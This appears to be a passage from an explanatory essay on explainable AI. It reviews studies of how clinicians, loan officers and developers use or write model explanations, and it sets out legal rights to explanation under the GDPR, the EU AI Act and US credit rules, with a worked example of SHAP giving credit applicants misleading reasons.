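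Three of the organisations had dashboards that helped engineers discuss the system with editors, who can recognise problems that engineers might not. At one organisation, the software had linked an article about arson attacks at a New York synagogue to one about Holocaust Memorial Day, and editors warned that this might be inappropriate. Explanations for readers were a lower priority. One engineer recalled that only one person, a student, had asked about the recommender in its first year.

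### What clinicians say they want

For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia. They showed the clinicians a prototype that predicts when a patient is about to deteriorate, with two conflicting explanations for each of two patients. For the first patient, one explanation method ranked the vital sign that had triggered the hospital's alarm first, and the other left it out. For the second, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

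The clinicians were not very concerned about these conflicts. They said they would examine the patient after an alert anyway, and several could think of cases where different evidence leads to the same decision. This is sensible if the examination will show whether the alert is right. But every alert in the study was correct, so we can't tell from the interviews how clinicians would respond to conflicting explanations of a false alarm.

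The clinicians did care whether an explanation was plausible to them, which is different from whether it accurately reflected how the model worked (its fidelity). Twelve of the 14 linked trust to agreement with their own clinical thinking, and one doctor preferred a method because "it fits with my ground truth".

Ten clinicians wanted information they could act on, such as trends in a patient's vital signs. One nurse pointed out that listing a long hospital stay as a risk factor adds little, because staff already know that long stays increase the risk of complications. Seven wanted explanations to be simple, short and optional. Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations matter less as clinicians become familiar with a tool. This is plausible, but they interviewed each clinician only once, so they did not observe such a change.

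In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) asked 15 German professionals in cardiovascular care to compare three explanations of one prediction about a patient with heart failure. Most preferred SHAP because its chart was easy to understand. They valued counterfactual explanations for suggesting what to do, but found Anchors, a method that explains a prediction with a short rule, too superficial.

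These preferences don't show which explanation would lead to better treatment. SHAP's chart doesn't reliably indicate what would happen if a laboratory value changed, even though it looks clear. A counterfactual explanation indicates only how the model's prediction would change. A drug that lowers a blood test value might reduce the predicted risk without helping the patient's heart. Haas and colleagues also caution against deriving treatment from counterfactuals without careful constraints.

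Clinicians want explanations, but they also want evidence of how well a tool performs. For *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic who were trying out a screening tool. The psychologists liked seeing the tool's uncertainty and the features for and against each prediction, but they would trust it only for low-risk tasks such as screening before an interview. They also asked for ongoing data on how well it worked.

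### Loan officers who chose not to look

People often decline explanations they could easily see. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes an experiment by the economist Alex Chan in which participants acted as loan officers and divided a real, interest-free $10,000 loan between two unemployed borrowers. An AI had rated one borrower low risk and the other high risk. About 80% of participants chose to see the ratings. When Chan offered an explanation of the ratings, only about 45% chose to see it.

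Some participants earned a bonus if the borrowers repaid. They were more likely than others to look at the ratings but also more likely to avoid the explanation, especially when they knew it might involve race and gender. In a version that drew attention to fairness audits, they skipped the explanation about 10 percentage points more often than participants whose pay didn't depend on repayment. The gap almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details, so a dislike of extra reading can't account for it.

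In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) reports that participants who learned from the explanations that the AI had penalised non-White or female borrowers were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. These overrides might count as mistakes in an experiment that measured only how well participants predicted repayment, but a borrower whom the AI had marked down for her race would probably consider them an improvement.

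A second experiment, which did not involve fairness, tested whether people recognise when an explanation would be useful. An AI had rated a loan high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to find out whether this gap was the reason. Then they learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate.

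This should have made the explanation more valuable. If the gap had caused the high rating, participants would now know that the AI was too pessimistic, and if it had not, they would have reason to take the rating seriously. Instead, the amount they were willing to pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when Chan guided them through the reasoning, in which case it increased by 23.7%.

She can't verify the AI's answer, but an explanation helps her in this case because she knows something the AI doesn't. The explanation also has to be faithful. If it wrongly cited the employment gap, she would dismiss a warning based on something else, such as a history of missed payments.

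Chan's findings suggest that interviews overstate how often people will look at explanations, particularly when an explanation could make a profitable decision uncomfortable. They don't prove that the clinicians were insincere, since the people Chan studied were a different group with different motives.

### Developers writing for nurses and patients

An explanation also has to make sense to its reader. In *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors*, Abba Omar, Nahar and colleagues (2025) had 124 participants in a graduate course, most with some experience as software engineers or data scientists, spend about eight hours on this problem. The participants designed explanations for an imaginary smartphone device that nurses or volunteers would use to screen people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness.

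The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of six versions of a written policy. Half the versions were a single sentence requiring clear and accessible explanations. The others added a detailed list of requirements, including non-technical language at an American eighth-grade reading level (about age 13). Some versions also gave a purpose, either protecting people's dignity or helping people work with the AI.

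The researchers judged only 2% of the explanations to be clear and accessible to end-users. Almost all participants (98%) highlighted parts of the eye image, often without saying how to interpret the highlighting, and 79% reported Cohen's kappa, a statistical measure of agreement. Yet 81% said they were writing for medical professionals and 48% for patients.

The detailed policy made no measurable difference to clarity, but it led more participants to disclose the device's limitations, mention its use of personal data and say how to report harm. Many still omitted these things. Stating a purpose had almost no effect. Participants also struggled to judge their own work. The researchers agreed with only two of the 31 who claimed to have evidence that their explanations were clear and accessible.

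These results have some limits. The researchers judged clarity themselves and acknowledge that they may have been stricter than nurses or patients would have been. The participants had practised using Anchors in class, which probably helps explain why 63% used it. Professional developers would normally know more about the device and its users, but many in Moshkovitz's survey also had trouble explaining results to end-users.

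Almost no participant named the organisation responsible for the device, although every version of the policy required this. A patient who wants to challenge a result needs that information more than a highlighted picture of her retina. Abba Omar and colleagues also note that end-users tend not to ask for technical details. They would rather know that an AI model is involved, what data it uses and whether outsiders have audited it.

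### Reasons owed to the affected person

A person affected by a decision can need an explanation even if it doesn't improve the decision, which is the benefit most arguments for explanations assume. Someone who was refused a bank loan, for example, may want to correct an error in her file, challenge an unlawful reason or improve her chances next time. Several laws give her some right to information.

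| Law | Who can use it | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15 | People subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People adversely affected by decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems | The AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |
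| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, Regulation B | Applicants refused credit, with or without AI | The specific principal reasons |

Lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR, which took effect in 2018, includes a right to an explanation. The regulation mentions one only in its preamble, which isn't binding. The EU Court of Justice largely settled the question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data.

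The court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that the agency could tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that cites trade secrets must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

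This right covers only fully automated decisions, but the same court had already interpreted that category broadly. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, the Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

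Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so it may formally apply already. But it depends on the category of high-risk systems, and suppliers' duties to give lenders information about those systems now start later, so it is uncertain how much an applicant can use Article 86 before December 2027.

American lenders have a more specific duty. They must give an applicant the principal reasons for a rejection, usually no more than four, such as "balances on bankcard or revolving accounts too high compared to credit limits". Saying only that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, lenders don't have to say how or why a factor counted against her, and they may pick the reasons by finding the factors on which her points fell furthest below average.

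### When a reason sends someone to fix the wrong thing

Comparing points with an average works well for a simple scorecard, in which each factor adds or subtracts a fixed number, but less well for a model in which factors interact. Suppose two lenders approve anyone who scores at least 600. An applicant with a short credit history and high card balances scores 570 with both. The table shows how her score would change.

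| Credit history and card balances | Score at lender A | Score at lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Short history, high balances (now) | 570 | 570 |
| Short history, low balances | 610 | 570 |
| Long history, high balances | 620 | 580 |
| Long history, low balances | 660 | 660 |

Both lenders use SHAP to choose the reasons for their notices, and compare the applicant with someone who has a long history and low balances. At lender A, high balances always lower the score by 40 points. At lender B, they lower it by 80 points if her history is long but have no effect if it is short, and SHAP averages these to 40. SHAP also attributes a loss of 50 points to her short history at both lenders, so she receives the same notice from each.

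If she pays down her cards, lender A will approve her but her score at lender B won't change. As in the sepsis example, SHAP has divided the total correctly, but she can't tell from the SHAP values what would happen if one factor changed.

A less faithful explanation could mislead her even more. For example, it might cite her high balances when the model had responded to several recent applications for credit, which often accompany them. If she disputed the balances, the lender could show its figures were correct, and neither would examine the real reason.

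Lenders can avoid some of these errors by changing her balances in the model and running it again, much as the EU court suggested. This would show how the two lenders differ. The result may go out of date if the lender retrains its model before she reapplies, so the lender should also state in the notice how long she can rely on it.

Even a true counterfactual can leave out the reason that matters most. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) gives the example of a woman who earns €50,000 a year and can't get a loan. The bank could truthfully tell her that she would have got it with an income of €100,000. But she would also have got it on her actual income if she had been a man. If the bank mentions only her income, she may try to earn more instead of challenging the discrimination.

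A bank that wants to avoid a lawsuit has a reason to choose the first explanation. The applicant can't easily find the second one herself because she has only one result and can't rerun the model. A regulator or outside auditor with access to the model could change the sex on many applications and see whether the decisions changed. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that a right to an explanation is the best remedy for people harmed by algorithms and suggested that audits could do more.

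*Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) uses a game-theoretic model to dispute the assumption that requiring full explanations benefits society. The model shows how such a law could do harm under certain assumptions, but not how often that would happen.

There is little evidence on whether notices help the people who receive them. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) compared people's preferences for three formats for explaining loan decisions. For approvals, people preferred a ranking of factors to a counterfactual explanation. For refusals, where a counterfactual should be most useful, they had no significant preference among the three formats.

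*Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm* (2020) studied customer satisfaction through a field experiment with a technology firm and several online experiments. It compared explanations of how an algorithm works with explanations of its purpose. People considered explanations of purpose fair even when an algorithm with a fair goal used an unfair method. A company that chose its notices by customer satisfaction could therefore discourage justified complaints.

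Applicants' preferences and satisfaction don't show whether they can act on a notice. To find out, a lender could send its usual list of reasons to some of the applicants it refuses, and send others the results of rerunning the model with changes they could realistically make. It could then compare how many in each group corrected an error, won an appeal or qualified for a loan within a year.
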